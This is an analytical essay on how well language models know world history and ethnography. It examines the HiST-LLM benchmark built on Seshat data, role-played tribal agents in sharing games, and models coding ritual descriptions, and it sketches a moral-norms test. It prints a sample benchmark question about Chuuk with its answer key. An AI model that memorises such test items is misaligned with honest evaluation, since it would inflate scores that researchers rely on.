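Seshat's builders picked 35 areas around the world and recorded the polities that held each one over time. Each area is roughly 100 kilometres square, according to *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (2026). Hauser and colleagues used 383 variables, from battle axes to debt relief. Coders had marked each variable as present or absent in a polity, adding "inferred" if they had little or no direct evidence but indirect evidence supported one of the two answers.

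One question concerns the Chuuk islands of Micronesia between 1775 and 1886. It names a characteristic, "supernatural enforcement of purity", and offers four answers:

- A: present
- B: inferred present
- C: inferred absent
- D: absent

Seshat's answer is B. Accounts from the early twentieth century describe water spirits that made people ill for breaking certain rules, such as abstaining from sex before visiting the spirits' reefs. The coder presumably chose "inferred" because these accounts describe a time after the period in the question.

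Hauser and colleagues told the models to act as history experts and showed them four solved questions on the same subject before each new one. The models had to summarise the evidence, then choose a letter even if they were unsure. The test has no entries marked "unknown", so a model couldn't earn credit for answering that something was unknown.

### Balanced accuracy

"Present" is the right answer to 47 percent of the questions, "absent" to 20 percent, "inferred absent" to 17 percent and "inferred present" to 16 percent. Hauser and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which is the percentage of right answers within each category, averaged across the four categories. A model that always answered "present" would get 47 percent of the questions right without knowing any history, but its balanced accuracy would be (100 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 25 percent, the same as random guessing.

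They also rescaled the scores so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100 percent:

adjusted score = (balanced accuracy − 25) / (100 − 25).

GPT-4-Turbo's balanced accuracy of 46.0 percent is (46.0 − 25) / 75 = 28.0 percent of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The table also gives each model's plain percentage of right answers, from Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* page.

| Model | Right answers | Balanced accuracy | Adjusted | Balanced accuracy, present or absent only |
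|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 53.0% | 46.0% | 28.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.9% | 44.7% | 26.3% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.2% | 40.8% | 21.1% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 52.7% | 39.5% | 19.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 48.0% | 39.0% | 18.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.4% | 35.6% | 14.1% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.9% | 33.6% | 11.5% | 57.6% |
| Always "present" | 47% | 25% | 0% | 50% |

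(One sentence in the paper gives a range of 37.3 to 43.8 percent for balanced accuracy. It contradicts the paper's own table and abstract, and probably survives from an earlier version that tested fewer models.)

Two of the models gave fewer right answers than a model that always answered "present" would have. Llama-3.1-70B gave the most right answers but came third on balanced accuracy.

The last column covers only the categories "present" and "absent", so guessing would score 50 percent. Hauser and colleagues used it to check whether the models lacked historical knowledge or only had trouble separating direct evidence from inference. GPT-4o did best, at 63.2 percent, which is much closer to guessing than to a perfect score. GPT-4-Turbo drops to fifth, so its lead in the full test comes from how it handled the "inferred" answers. The paper doesn't explain how an answer of "inferred present"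 was scored in this column when the entry was "present", which makes the figures hard to interpret precisely.

### Regions and periods

The models did worst on Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa, but they did not do best on Europe.

| Region | Areas | Questions | GPT-4-Turbo | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 5 | 2,178 | 49.2% | 42.1% |
| Central and South Asia | 6 | 8,140 | 46.7% | 40.7% |
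| North America | 2 | 1,915 | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| North Africa and West Asia | 5 | 8,525 | 46.1% | 39.5% |
| East and South-East Asia | 7 | 8,432 | 44.7% | 39.4% |
| Europe | 5 | 4,828 | 44.4% | 38.9% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2 | 1,547 | 42.6% | 36.5% |
| Oceania | 3 | 1,012 | 38.0% | 35.5% |

Hauser and colleagues suggest that the models may be biased toward the Americas and neglect Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa. The regional results are weak evidence for this, because some regions contain very few areas. About 87 percent of the North American questions concern the area around Cahokia, a Native American settlement near present-day St Louis, so the large amount of text about the modern United States would be little help. The Niger Inland Delta accounts for 84 percent of the questions on sub-Saharan Africa. Scores also differ within Oceania, where the models averaged 40 percent on Hawaii, above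 their European average, and 31 percent on Chuuk.

The scores for single areas suggest a different pattern. The nine areas with the lowest averages, between 29 and 35 percent, are spread over six of the eight regions and include Iceland. Several, such as Chuuk, Oro in Papua New Guinea, the Kapuasi Basin in Borneo and the lowland Andes, were home to small-scale societies until recent centuries. The models may be less accurate about small societies than about large states, whichever continent they are on. That would be a problem for a test based on the Atlas, which includes many small societies. But each of the nine areas has fewer than 300 questions, and the polities there may date mostly from recent centuries, a period on which the models did worse everywhere.

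The test's oddest result is that the models did worse on more recent periods. GPT-4-Turbo's balanced accuracy was 55.3 percent for 8000 to 6000 BCE and 38.7 percent for 1500 to 2000 CE, and the average of all seven models fell from 45.1 to 35.7 percent. Hauser and colleagues think the models handle the limited knowledge we have of early history better than the complexity of later periods.

A simpler explanation is that general rules work better for early societies. One question is whether people in south-western Iran had written fiction between 7800 and 7200 BCE. Anyone who knows that writing came thousands of years later can answer it without knowing anything about that society. By 1600 CE, writing, courts and officials existed in many places but not in others, so correct answers require knowledge of the particular polity. Balanced accuracy doesn't remove this advantage, because a good general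 rule gets both the "present" and the "absent" entries right. A high score for an early period is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned much about the societies of that period.

### Law, religion and ideology

The subjects closest to morality were among the hardest for most of the models.

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4-Turbo | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social complexity | 8,167 | 48.7% | 43.4% |
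| Well-being | 1,845 | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Warfare | 9,157 | 45.5% | 41.2% |
| Institutions | 2,078 | 47.6% | 41.0% |
| Cults and rituals | 3,144 | 45.8% | 38.7% |
| Legal system | 1,736 | 50.1% | 37.6% |
| Social mobility | 851 | 38.6% | 36.7% |
| Religion and normative ideology | 8,334 | 42.8% | 36.0% |
| Discrimination | 796 | 42.0% | 36.0% |
| Economy | 469 | 39.4% | 36.0% |

*Can ChatGPT Pass a PhD-Level History Test?*, an announcement by the Complexity Science Hub, where several of the researchers work, lists law as one of the two subjects on which the models did best. This is true of GPT-4-Turbo, but law ranks sixth of ten subjects when all seven models are averaged. GPT-3.5 scored 31.4 percent on law and the smallest Llama model scored 29.2 percent, not far above guessing.

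"Religion and normative ideology" includes the Chuuk question about purity. Its other questions cover whether a polity's ideology distinguished men from women or encouraged people to pay for public goods, and whether rulers became gods when they died. GPT-4-Turbo scored 42.8 percent in this category, or about 24 percent after adjustment, compared with 32 percent for social complexity.

### What a low score means

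These scores measure how often a model agrees with Seshat, so mistakes in Seshat lower them. Specialists had reviewed about 14,000 of the entries before Seshat's team used them in published research. Graduate-level research assistants coded the other 22,000 under supervision, without that review. Based on past experience, Hauser and colleagues expect that a review would change fewer than 5 percent of entries. If so, mistakes explain very little of the gap between 46 and 100 percent.

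That estimate seems optimistic for religion, because few of Seshat's codes on early China matched the specialists' codes in Slingerland and colleagues' comparison. The research that prompted the expert reviews has also focused on social complexity and warfare, so entries on ideology may have had less checking on average. The models' low scores on religion could therefore reflect gaps in their knowledge, poor entries, or both. The published dataset, *HiST-LLM* (2025), marks which entries had the extra review, so a researcher could investigate this by scoring entries with and without it separately within each subject.

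Even a correct entry may depend on the coder's judgment about what counts as an inference. Two of the solved examples that Hauser and colleagues showed the models concern rituals, and in both the coder relied on something being missing from the sources. For the Akkadian Empire, a detailed source doesn't mention any risk of death in a ritual, and the coder chose "absent". For Tokugawa Japan, the coder reasoned that a ritual almost certainly didn't involve fasting if the sources don't mention it, and chose "inferred absent". A historian who knew both cases perfectly could easily choose a different label from the coder's for one of them and be marked wrong.

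The prompts may also have lowered the models' scores. The general instructions list the answers in a different order from the questions, so B means "absent" in the instructions and "inferred present" in the questions. The solved examples follow the order in the questions, and most models probably did the same, but nobody has measured the effect.

Hauser and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of expert knowledge. They are probably right about models from 2024, but no experts took the test. A specialist on the Shang dynasty answering from memory might do badly on Chuuk, and two specialists on the same polity would disagree about some entries. Without a human score, it isn't clear how far above 46 percent a knowledgeable person would score. Hauser and colleagues suggest testing people in future work.

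The confidence intervals are also too narrow. GPT-4-Turbo's runs from 45.5 to 46.5 percent, which would be valid only if the questions were independent. But Galton's problem applies across time as well as distance, because successive polities in one area often share institutions. Seshat's assistants also sometimes copied an entry forward from one polity to the next. A model that is wrong about the first polity will then be wrong about the later ones.

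### Newer models and other history tests

Hauser and colleagues ran the test in August 2024, and nobody appears to have published HiST-LLM scores for later models. The Complexity Science Hub announced plans to test newer models such as OpenAI's o3, but Stanford AIMS Lab's page still lists only the original seven. *Reasoning4Sciences* reports that, as of June 2026, researchers had not systematically evaluated dedicated reasoning models on historical tasks. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4-Turbo and would probably do better, but how much better is unknown.

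A high score from a newer model would need careful interpretation, because the questions, answers and coders' explanations have been online since January 2025 and the model may have been trained on them. Hauser and colleagues consider such contamination less serious for a test of factual knowledge. That is partly right, since a model that learned about Tokugawa rituals from Seshat does know something about them. But it may also have memorised the label "inferred absent" without learning anything else about Japan. Future tests could also become circular. Coding by hand takes years, as Zsambok (2026) explains in *Persuasively Wrong*, and Seshat's team has tried using language models to generate data on uprisings and coups, which Reddish (2026) also discusses in *The Feverish Library*. If a future test included such data, researchers would be grading models partly against other models' answers.

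Models' scores differ widely from one history test to another. GPT-4-Turbo got 95.8 percent on a multiple-choice test of high-school world history, about twice its score on HiST-LLM. In *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, Hutchinson (2026) argues that researchers should examine such tests the way historians examine documents, by asking how they were made and what they can reliably show. He compared five tests and found that models did much worse when the questions were not in their training data, covered the whole world instead of the West, or required written answers instead of multiple choice.

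Hutchinson concludes that the models recognise familiar patterns but can't yet reason historically. He submitted the article in November 2025, so his conclusion doesn't cover the models of 2026. The tests he compared presumably also differ in difficulty, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one feature. His point about format applies to HiST-LLM, where a model can pick the right letter for a bad reason, but his point about the West fits less well because Europe came sixth of eight regions.

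Some newer tests use open-ended questions. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one built from the Chinese imperial examinations and reports that even the best of 18 models struggled with complex research questions. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) uses Polish school-leaving examinations and compares models with human candidates, which HiST-LLM does not do. It also cites an earlier test, HiBenchLLM, in which models did worse on content from outside the English-speaking world, including French history. Seshat's coders relied mostly on English-language sources, so HiST-LLM may underestimate that weakness.

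The Database of Religious History would suit a similar test because specialists write its entries and can record that they disagree. Hauser and colleagues put its size at over 250,000 data points. No published test of language models appears to use it. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026), a study on a related subject, put 150 questions about everyday ethical decisions to 27 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and recorded whether their answers mentioned religion. This measures part of a model's default profile and shows little about what the model knows of any particular religion.

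### Institutions and moral norms

Much of HiST-LLM's design would suit a test of moral norms. Each question names a society and a period, the scoring gives no credit for always choosing the most common answer, and the dataset includes the coder's reasons, so anyone can dispute an entry. The four answer options would be harder to reuse because, as Hauser and colleagues point out, the Atlas and the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample don't record whether a practice is unknown or disputed, or how it changed over time.

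The bigger difference is that most of Seshat's variables record whether something existed, which doesn't show whether people approved of it. The entry on chattel slavery in Hawaii between 1778 and 1819 is "absent" because the coder judged the lowest class, the *kauwā*, to be outcasts rather than slaves. A model that gets this right knows something about Hawaiian society, but the question doesn't cover whether Hawaiians would have thought slavery wrong. Seshat's legal entries, on matters such as leases and the state's power to seize property, have a similar limit, because a state's law can differ from what its subjects consider right.

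A polity can also be too large to have one morality. Seshat treats the British Empire from 1850 to 1968 as a single polity. This is reasonable for a question about its army, but a question about premarital sex would have no single answer because the empire included both London and Kikuyu villages.

Balanced accuracy would need more care with the Atlas, where some answers are much rarer than any in HiST-LLM. HiST-LLM's rarest answer accounts for 16 percent of the questions, but the Atlas's column on premarital sex has six categories, and only 10 of its 574 coded societies had trial marriage. Because balanced accuracy weights each category equally, those 10 would determine a sixth of a model's score, and each would count as much as about 20 of the societies that freely permitted premarital sex. One mistaken entry among the 10 could change the score by 1.7 percentage points, more than the gap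 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o on HiST-LLM.

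## What models do when given ethnographic text

HiST-LLM tests what a model learned in training about places like Chuuk. A model may fail because its training text contained too little about them. Researchers can rule out that explanation by putting a description of the society in the prompt. A wrong answer then suggests that the description left something out or that the model couldn't infer the answer from it.

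One team had a model read about a society and then act as one of its members, and concluded that models imitate small societies well enough for trial runs of experiments. Another team had models code ethnographic texts, as research assistants do, and found that they can't reliably code a page of ethnography.

### Sharing a day's wages

The role-play used two games about sharing money, because researchers had already run them with people in small-scale societies. In the ultimatum game, a proposer receives a sum and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares; if not, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible. In the dictator game, the other player can't refuse, so fear of refusal can't explain a gift.

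In the ultimatum game, university students in cities from Pittsburgh to Tokyo usually offer 42 to 48 percent of the money on average. In 1996 the Machiguenga, who farm small forest plots in the Peruvian Amazon, offered far less and rejected almost no offers. To find out whether the Machiguenga result was a fluke, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2004), in *Overview and Synthesis*, compared how people played the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, gardeners, herders and farmers. Twelve experienced field researchers recruited the players, who did not know who their partners were. The stakes were usually worth a day's wages or more.

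Average offers ranged from 25 percent among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57 percent in Lamalera, an Indonesian fishing village. The Tsimané of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, although nearly half were 30 percent or less. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, refused 13 of 55. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers above half about as often as low ones. People in every society departed from purely selfish play. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) report in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* that people shared more in societies that were more involved in markets and where cooperation brought greater benefits in daily life.

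People in the same society also differed a lot. Group membership explained only about 12 percent of the variation in individual offers. Among the Hadza, players offered 40 percent on average in a large camp and 27 percent in small camps.

### Turning web pages into players

González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, built what they call synthetic cultural agents for six societies: the Hadza, Machiguenga, Tsimané, Aché, Orma and Yanomami. Henrich and colleagues had ultimatum results for all of these except the Yanomami. The method has five steps:

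1. A program searches Google for "What characterizes the Hadza tribe?" and downloads the top pages.
2. It cuts the pages into passages of about 2,000 words and selects up to ten that best match the request.
3. A language model, GPT-4 in the published code, uses the passages to write a short profile covering the society's way of life, economy, kinship, politics and values.
4. GPT-3.5 receives the profile, with an instruction to answer as a representative member of the tribe.
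5. GPT-3.5 reads the rules of a game and one possible split of the money, then answers yes or no and explains why.

The team used 11 splits, from giving nothing to giving everything, and asked about each one 100 times. They also ran the games with GPT-3.5 and no profile, as a stand-in for WEIRD players.

González Bonorino and colleagues suggest trying out an experiment on agents before running it with people, because fieldwork is expensive and takes up the time of people who may gain little from it. They don't want agents to replace people. A trial on agents could help a researcher improve the instructions or make a first guess at how a people who have never played the games, such as the Yanomami, might play them.

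They argue that a broad resemblance is enough for that purpose, and they believe they found one. None of the agents was purely selfish, and agents for different societies behaved differently, in ways that seemed to fit what anthropologists had written. For example, the Machiguenga and Tsimané cooperate mostly within the family, while the Aché share meat among households. The Machiguenga and Tsimané agents were more willing than the Aché agent to give another player nothing. The Hadza agent often refused low offers, as real Hadza had.

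### Agents and people compared

The appendix gives every yes-or-no count, so readers can check the resemblance to the field results. The table covers the ultimatum game in the five societies where people have played it. Low offers are 20 percent or less, which for the agents means 10 and 20 percent.

| Society | People's average offer | Average offer the agent agreed to make | Low offers people refused | Low offers the agent refused |
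|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aché | 48% | 55% | 0 of 2 | 158 of 200 |
| Orma | 44% | 58% | none received | 154 of 200 |
| Tsimané | 37% | 56% | 0 of 5 | 149 of 200 |
| Hadza | 33% | 55% | 9 of 21 | 173 of 200 |
| Machiguenga | 26% | 57% | 1 of 10 | 107 of 200 |

The two averages are only loosely comparable, because each person made a single offer while the agents judged every possible offer separately. Still, people's averages differ by up to 22 percentage points between societies and the agents' by only 4, a severe case of the compression that Eriksson and colleagues found for everyday norms. The Machiguenga made the lowest offers of the five societies, but their agent was the most willing to offer 60 percent, agreeing to it in 75 of 100 trials.

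All six agents agreed to 60 percent at least as often as to any other offer, and GPT-3.5 without a profile also chose 60 percent most often. So the agents' generosity probably comes mostly from the model's default behaviour rather than the profiles.

The agents did better on low offers. The Hadza agent refused the most, as the Hadza themselves had, and the Machiguenga agent refused the fewest. The other three peoples received too few low offers to show how they would usually respond. But the agents refused far too often overall. The real Aché and Tsimané refused no offers at all. The agents turned down equal splits in 17 to 46 percent of trials, and even the entire sum in 17 to 44 percent.

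González Bonorino and colleagues suggest that refusal rates may be high because the profiles draw on current web pages, and these societies have become more involved in markets. But university students live in market economies and refuse offers less often than the Hadza did, so market involvement is a poor explanation for refusing half the money, let alone all of it.

### Dictators who refuse to decide

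Results were worse in the dictator game. In the field, a dictator has to choose some division of the money, but the agents could reject every division, and they did so in 97 percent of trials. They answered yes to 13 of 600 questions about an equal split.

The wording of the prompt may explain this result. In the prompt, an experimenter "proposes that you give at most" a certain amount, and the agent answers whether it accepts. A "no" could mean that the amount was too high or too low, or that the agent objected to the limit. In a sense the result supports the idea of trial runs, because it should lead a researcher to rewrite the question before taking it to the field, but it can't be used to learn how much the Orma share.

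About a third of the few yes answers were to giving nothing, more than to any other split. The Tsimané agent agreed to this 21 times in 100, the Orma agent 11 times and the Hadza agent 7 times, which would make the Tsimané the least generous of the three. In the field, Henrich and colleagues found average gifts of 32 percent among the Tsimané, 31 percent among the Orma and 20 percent among the Hadza. The agents' order is the reverse of people's. With three societies this could easily be chance, and willingness to give nothing isn't the same as the average gift, but it is no evidence of a match. (The appendix to *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* has the Orma giving 40 to 50 percent as dictators and offering 31 percent in the ultimatum game. It seems to have swapped the two games.)

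The dictator game is also a poor choice for comparing results from different methods. Henrich and colleagues call it a "weak situation", meaning little constrains the players' choices, so details of wording and setting can have large effects. In the ultimatum game, the risk of refusal limits how low a sensible proposer can go.

As dictator, the Yanomami agent said yes to only 4 of 1,100 questions. González Bonorino and colleagues describe this as closer to purely selfish behaviour, but a selfish dictator would agree to give nothing every time, and this agent agreed to that in only 1 of 100 trials. In a later version of the paper, they speculate that the Yanomami might refuse because exchanges create lasting obligations they may not want. Fieldwork could test that idea, but the agent's refusals are weak support for it because the other agents also refused nearly everything.

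### What the significance tests show

The main statistical tests check whether the share of yes answers differs between the agents after accounting for the size of the split. The differences were highly significant in both games. But the tests compare the agents only with one another. Mixing up the labels, so that the Hadza agent's answers appeared under "Aché" and the Machiguenga agent's under "Orma", would leave every p-value unchanged.

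The tests can't show that the differences come from the societies. Each agent appears to be based on a single profile, which the model reread for every trial. Two profiles of the same people, written from different web pages, might also produce significantly different answers. A fairer test would use several profiles for each society and check whether the answers differed less within societies than between them.

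The paper misreports one comparison. According to the main text, the Hadza agent refused low offers significantly more often than both the Tsimané and Machiguenga agents. The appendix supports this for the Machiguenga agent, but the difference from the Tsimané agent is far from significant (p = 0.205).

### Had the model already seen the results?

The field experiments are famous, so the profiles might contain their results, in which case the agents could match people by copying those results. The appendix lists retrieved pages only for the Hadza: a National Geographic encyclopedia entry, the Wikipedia article, a blog post about their supposedly depression-proof lifestyle, a radio network's story on their gut bacteria, and a conservation charity's page about their land. The short excerpts in the appendix don't mention the games, though the full pages might.

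GPT-3.5 could also have learned the results in pretraining. In the later version, *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja concede that the comparison fails a standard proposed by other economists, which requires the human results to be absent from the model's training data. They call the study a proof of concept and recommend a better test, in which researchers would build an agent for a people who have never played the games, run the games on it, and only then play them with the people themselves.

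Leakage is a less serious concern because the match is poor. A model that reproduced the published results would be unlikely to predict that the Machiguenga offer 60 percent.

The list of pages also shows that the profiles contain little ethnography in the usual sense. González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that most of the sources are by WEIRD writers, and they suggest using songs and stories that ethnographers have collected. Better sources might not fix the predictions, because a people's ideals can differ from how they play the games. The Hadza have a strong ethic of sharing, yet they gave away only a fifth of the money in the dictator game. In one published example, the Hadza agent refused an offer of 60 percent because receiving more than the proposer would go against Hadza egalitarianism. The agent turned a general value into a rule that the Hadza may never have applied to such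 a case.

### Models as coders

Coding ethnographies is easier for a model in one respect, because it only has to report what is in the text. Alfano and colleagues recommended language models for this after their word lists produced many false alarms. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), Goodall, Shilton and colleagues tested the idea on rituals. Their team included Daniel Mullins, one of the two people who hand-coded the seven moral values for Curry and colleagues.

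One study used 567 descriptions of rituals in 73 cultures from eHRAF World Cultures. Half were longer than about 650 words, and the longest had nearly 9,000. One expert had already coded them for almost all of 115 features, such as whether a ritual was a funeral, whether people danced, and how strong their emotions were. A second dataset recorded whether people sang, chanted, prayed, marched, danced or otherwise moved in unison. Two people had independently coded each text for these six features and then settled their disagreements.

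The seven models ranged from small versions of Llama and Qwen to DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Six of them received the text, a definition of each feature and a list of permitted answers, and had to reply with numbers only. The seventh, Perplexity Sonar, could search the web, so it received only the names of the ritual and culture and the publication details. It did no better than the others.

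### How F1 works

About 84 percent of the correct answers in the main dataset were "absent", so a model could get most answers right by never finding anything. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of a model's "present" answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the features really present that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

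F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both measures are high. Suppose people danced in 15 of 100 rituals, and a model reports dancing in 20, including 9 of the 15. The table compares the model with two coders who don't read the texts.

| Coder | Precision | Recall | F1 | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 83% |
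| Always "present" | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 15% |
| Always "absent" | undefined | 0 | 0 | 85% |

The model gets fewer answers right than a coder who always writes "absent", but it is the only one of the three that can identify where people danced.

On the main dataset, average F1 ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, though one sentence in the paper gives the best score as 0.47. DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, did best when they coded related features together and the researchers took the most common of ten answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.39 and GPT-5 Nano 0.37 without the ten repetitions, which the researchers ran only on open models to save money. The smallest Llama and Qwen models stayed below 0.25.

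Goodall and colleagues point out that all the models beat a coder who always gives the most common answer, which has an F1 of about 0.02. That baseline is very easy to beat because the most common answer for most features is "absent". Always answering "present" would score 0.28 on a yes-or-no feature found in 16 percent of the texts. By that standard, the smallest models may have learned nothing useful from reading the texts, and the best ones had a real but modest advantage. For comparison, the word lists of Alfano and colleagues had an F1 of about 0.31 for family values, judging by their published counts.

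### Dancing is easier than discomfort

The models did best on features that an ethnographer would normally state outright. The best models scored above 0.60 on the purpose of a ritual, such as an initiation or a funeral, and on movements and sounds such as dancing and singing. They scored below 0.30 on psychological discomfort, emotional arousal and the form of the ritual, which a coder usually has to infer. The models' odds of detecting a feature with more than two possible answers were 90 percent lower than for a yes-or-no feature.

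Longer texts caused more false positives. A long account of a wedding may also mention drums, tears and a dance at another ceremony, which gives a model more chances to wrongly report them as part of the wedding. Difficult prose and varied vocabulary made no clear difference. Scores were slightly lower for texts about Oceania and, for most models, North America.

Human coders also found some features hard. On the six features of moving or making sounds in unison, the two coders' average kappa was 0.57, almost the same as the 0.58 that Curry and colleagues reported for moral values. Kappa was 0.92 for singing but only 0.25 for general movement in unison. Models tended to do better where the coders agreed more, with a correlation of 0.61. Goodall and colleagues conclude that human agreement sets an approximate ceiling on the models' accuracy. Six features are too few to establish this, though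 it is plausible because nobody can match a partly arbitrary standard.

The best average F1 on these six features was 0.54. F1 and kappa are different measures, but their values are close when a feature is rare, so the best model agreed with the final human codes nearly as well as two people agreed with each other. This comparison somewhat favors the model, because the final codes were settled after a discussion, and each person would probably match them better than they matched the other's first attempt. Still, the models look better by this comparison than an F1 of 0.41 on the main dataset suggests. For nearly all the features in that dataset, only one person coded the texts, so nobody knows how well a second person would have scored.

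### Opposite mistakes

The human coders missed 51 percent of the features that were present but rarely reported one that was absent, with a false positive rate of 4 percent. Most of the models, by contrast, reported features too readily. The small Llama model was the most extreme, answering "present" for more than 98 percent of absent features. GPT-OSS and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were more balanced but still gave more false positives than the human coders did.

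These mistakes would not cancel out in a large table. If models replaced human coders halfway through a project, the societies coded later would seem to have more of almost everything. A researcher might then mistake the change of coder for a difference between regions or periods.

Agreement between the models was also poor, with an average kappa of 0.23, so combining their votes may not help much. Some of this disagreement must come from the weakest models, since one that labels nearly everything "present" can't agree well with a more selective one. Agreement among the three or four strongest models would be more informative.

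A model's consistency is some guide to its accuracy. When at least 91 percent of its repeated answers were the same, the answer was right 81 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent when half or fewer matched. But a coder who always wrote "absent" would be right about 84 percent of the time across the dataset, so a researcher couldn't accept the consistent answers without checking them.

### From rituals to moral norms

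None of this measures how well models code moral norms. Some norms should be about as easy to code as dancing, for example when an ethnographer writes that a dead man's brothers were expected to kill in return. Others look more like the hard features. For the Ethnographic Atlas's column on premarital sex, a coder has to judge from scattered remarks whether people censured it weakly or only when a pregnancy followed. The results for rituals suggest that models would do poorly on this, but those results may not carry over to moral norms.

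The scores are also a poor guide to what the best models can do now. The seven models did not include the largest from OpenAI or Anthropic, and GPT-5 Nano was the smallest version of GPT-5. All had to answer without explaining their reasoning, which may have lowered their scores most on features that require inference. Goodall and colleagues also gave the models no worked examples and did not train them for the task, although earlier research suggests that both can help. Current models would probably do better, especially on long texts, but they still couldn't recover details that the ethnographer left out.

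For now, Goodall and colleagues recommend checking models' codes against human ones, except for concrete yes-or-no features that the text states explicitly. This is sensible advice for any model not tested on the variable in question.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies' data disagree much less than their titles do. González Bonorino and colleagues looked for a broad resemblance and counted differences between agents as much of the evidence for it. Goodall and colleagues compared each answer with a human one. The agents also do badly by that stricter standard, as the Machiguenga offers show. They ran on GPT-3.5, a much older model than most of those that coded rituals. González Bonorino's team reports that using GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as players brought no significant gain in reasoning or coherence, but doesn't report whether their offers were closer to people's.

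The tasks also require different abilities. A model could code every passage about Hadza sharing correctly and still predict Hadza offers badly, because the passages describe an ethic and the game measures what people do with money anonymously. Coding comes closer to testing whether a model understands a society's moral norms. But because the model is given the text, even a perfect score would not show how much it knows about that society without it.

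## How a moral test from coded ethnographies could be built

To test what a model learned about a society in training, researchers would have to ask about the society by name, without supplying the ethnography, and compare the model's answer with a coded entry. Supplying the text would test reading comprehension instead. The Ethnographic Atlas's column on premarital sex is a sensible first item because it records a moral rule that varies widely across societies.

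### One item from start to finish

In Gray's codebook this is column 78, "Norms of Premarital Sexual Behavior of Girls".

| Category in the codebook | Societies | Share of those with an entry |
|---|---|---|
| "Freely permitted, even if pregnancy results" | 205 | 35.7% |
| "Insistence on virginity" | 146 | 25.4% |
| "Prohibited but weakly censured and not infrequent" | 114 | 19.9% |
| "Allowed, censured only if pregnancy results" | 52 | 9.1% |
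| "Early marriage of females (at or before puberty)" | 47 | 8.2% |
| "Trial marriage, promiscuous relations prohibited" | 10 | 1.7% |
| Missing data | 693 | |

The codebook also lists a seventh category, "Patrilineal (sons)", with 393 societies. It was evidently copied by mistake from a nearby column on inheritance, and it would bring the total to 1,660 societies instead of 1,267. A program that turned the codebook directly into questions would include this category among the model's answer choices.

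The real categories also need some work. "Prohibited but weakly censured and not infrequent" combines a rule, a reaction, and how often girls broke the rule, so it is unclear how to classify a society with a weak reaction and few offenders. The "early marriage" category records when girls married, so it doesn't show what people thought of premarital sex. Only ten societies had trial marriage, which is too few for a reliable score.

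A first version could leave out early marriage and trial marriage and merge the other four categories into two answers. That gives 257 societies that permitted premarital sex (including those that censured a pregnancy) and 260 that prohibited it. Merging hides the difference between insisting on virginity and mild disapproval, so a second version could keep all four categories and give partial credit for an answer close to the correct one.

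The question also needs a date, because an undated question about Ngeca, the Kikuyu community whose courtship customs broke down, could have two right answers. By about 1970, "secondary schoolboy" had replaced "junior warrior" as an important status for teenage boys there, according to Cultural Survival.

D-PLACE attaches a year, a location and sources to its entries. For example, D-PLACE's *Value Set Bohogue/Marital residence with kin* gives the year 1860 for the Bohogue, a people of western North America. If the premarital column has an entry for them with the same date, the question could be: *According to ethnographic accounts, did the Bohogue of western North America permit or prohibit sex before marriage for girls around 1860?*

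The first four words are needed because we can check what the accounts report but can no longer establish what the Bohogue thought in 1860. The three sources for the Bohogue residence entry date from 1938, 1943 and 1960, at least 78 years later, so the ethnographers must have relied on older records or on people's memories.

For peoples in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, the question should also name the community, because each entry there describes one locality.

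The 693 societies with missing data, 55 percent of the total, should not count toward the score. A society with a blank may still have had a rule, recorded in a book that no coder consulted, so neither "no rule" nor "unknown" can be treated as the right answer. Leaving these societies out may change the already uneven regional balance, so researchers should report a score for each region as well as an overall score.

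Researchers could ask each question twice, once with "I don't know" as an option and once without. A model that declines half the questions and gets 85 percent of the rest right is more useful than one that answers everything and gets 65 percent right, even if the two score the same without the "I don't know" option. Researchers could also include a few invented peoples to test how readily a model makes up a norm.

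### What a model could score without knowing the society

Suppose a test has 100 societies, of which 60 permit premarital sex and 40 prohibit it. A model that always answers "permit" is right 60 percent of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50 percent.

Balanced accuracy doesn't detect a more sophisticated shortcut, copying the answer of the nearest coded neighbour. If copying is right for 70 of the 100 societies, a model that gets 72 right beats this rule by only two, which could easily be luck. Its total is therefore little evidence that it knows anything about particular peoples.

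Researchers can learn more by splitting the societies into those that match their nearest neighbour and those that differ from it. The numbers here are invented.

| Who answers | Right on the 70 that match a neighbour | Right on the 30 that differ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the neighbour | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Tossing a coin | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Model A | 67 | 5 | 72 |
| Model B | 50 | 22 | 72 |

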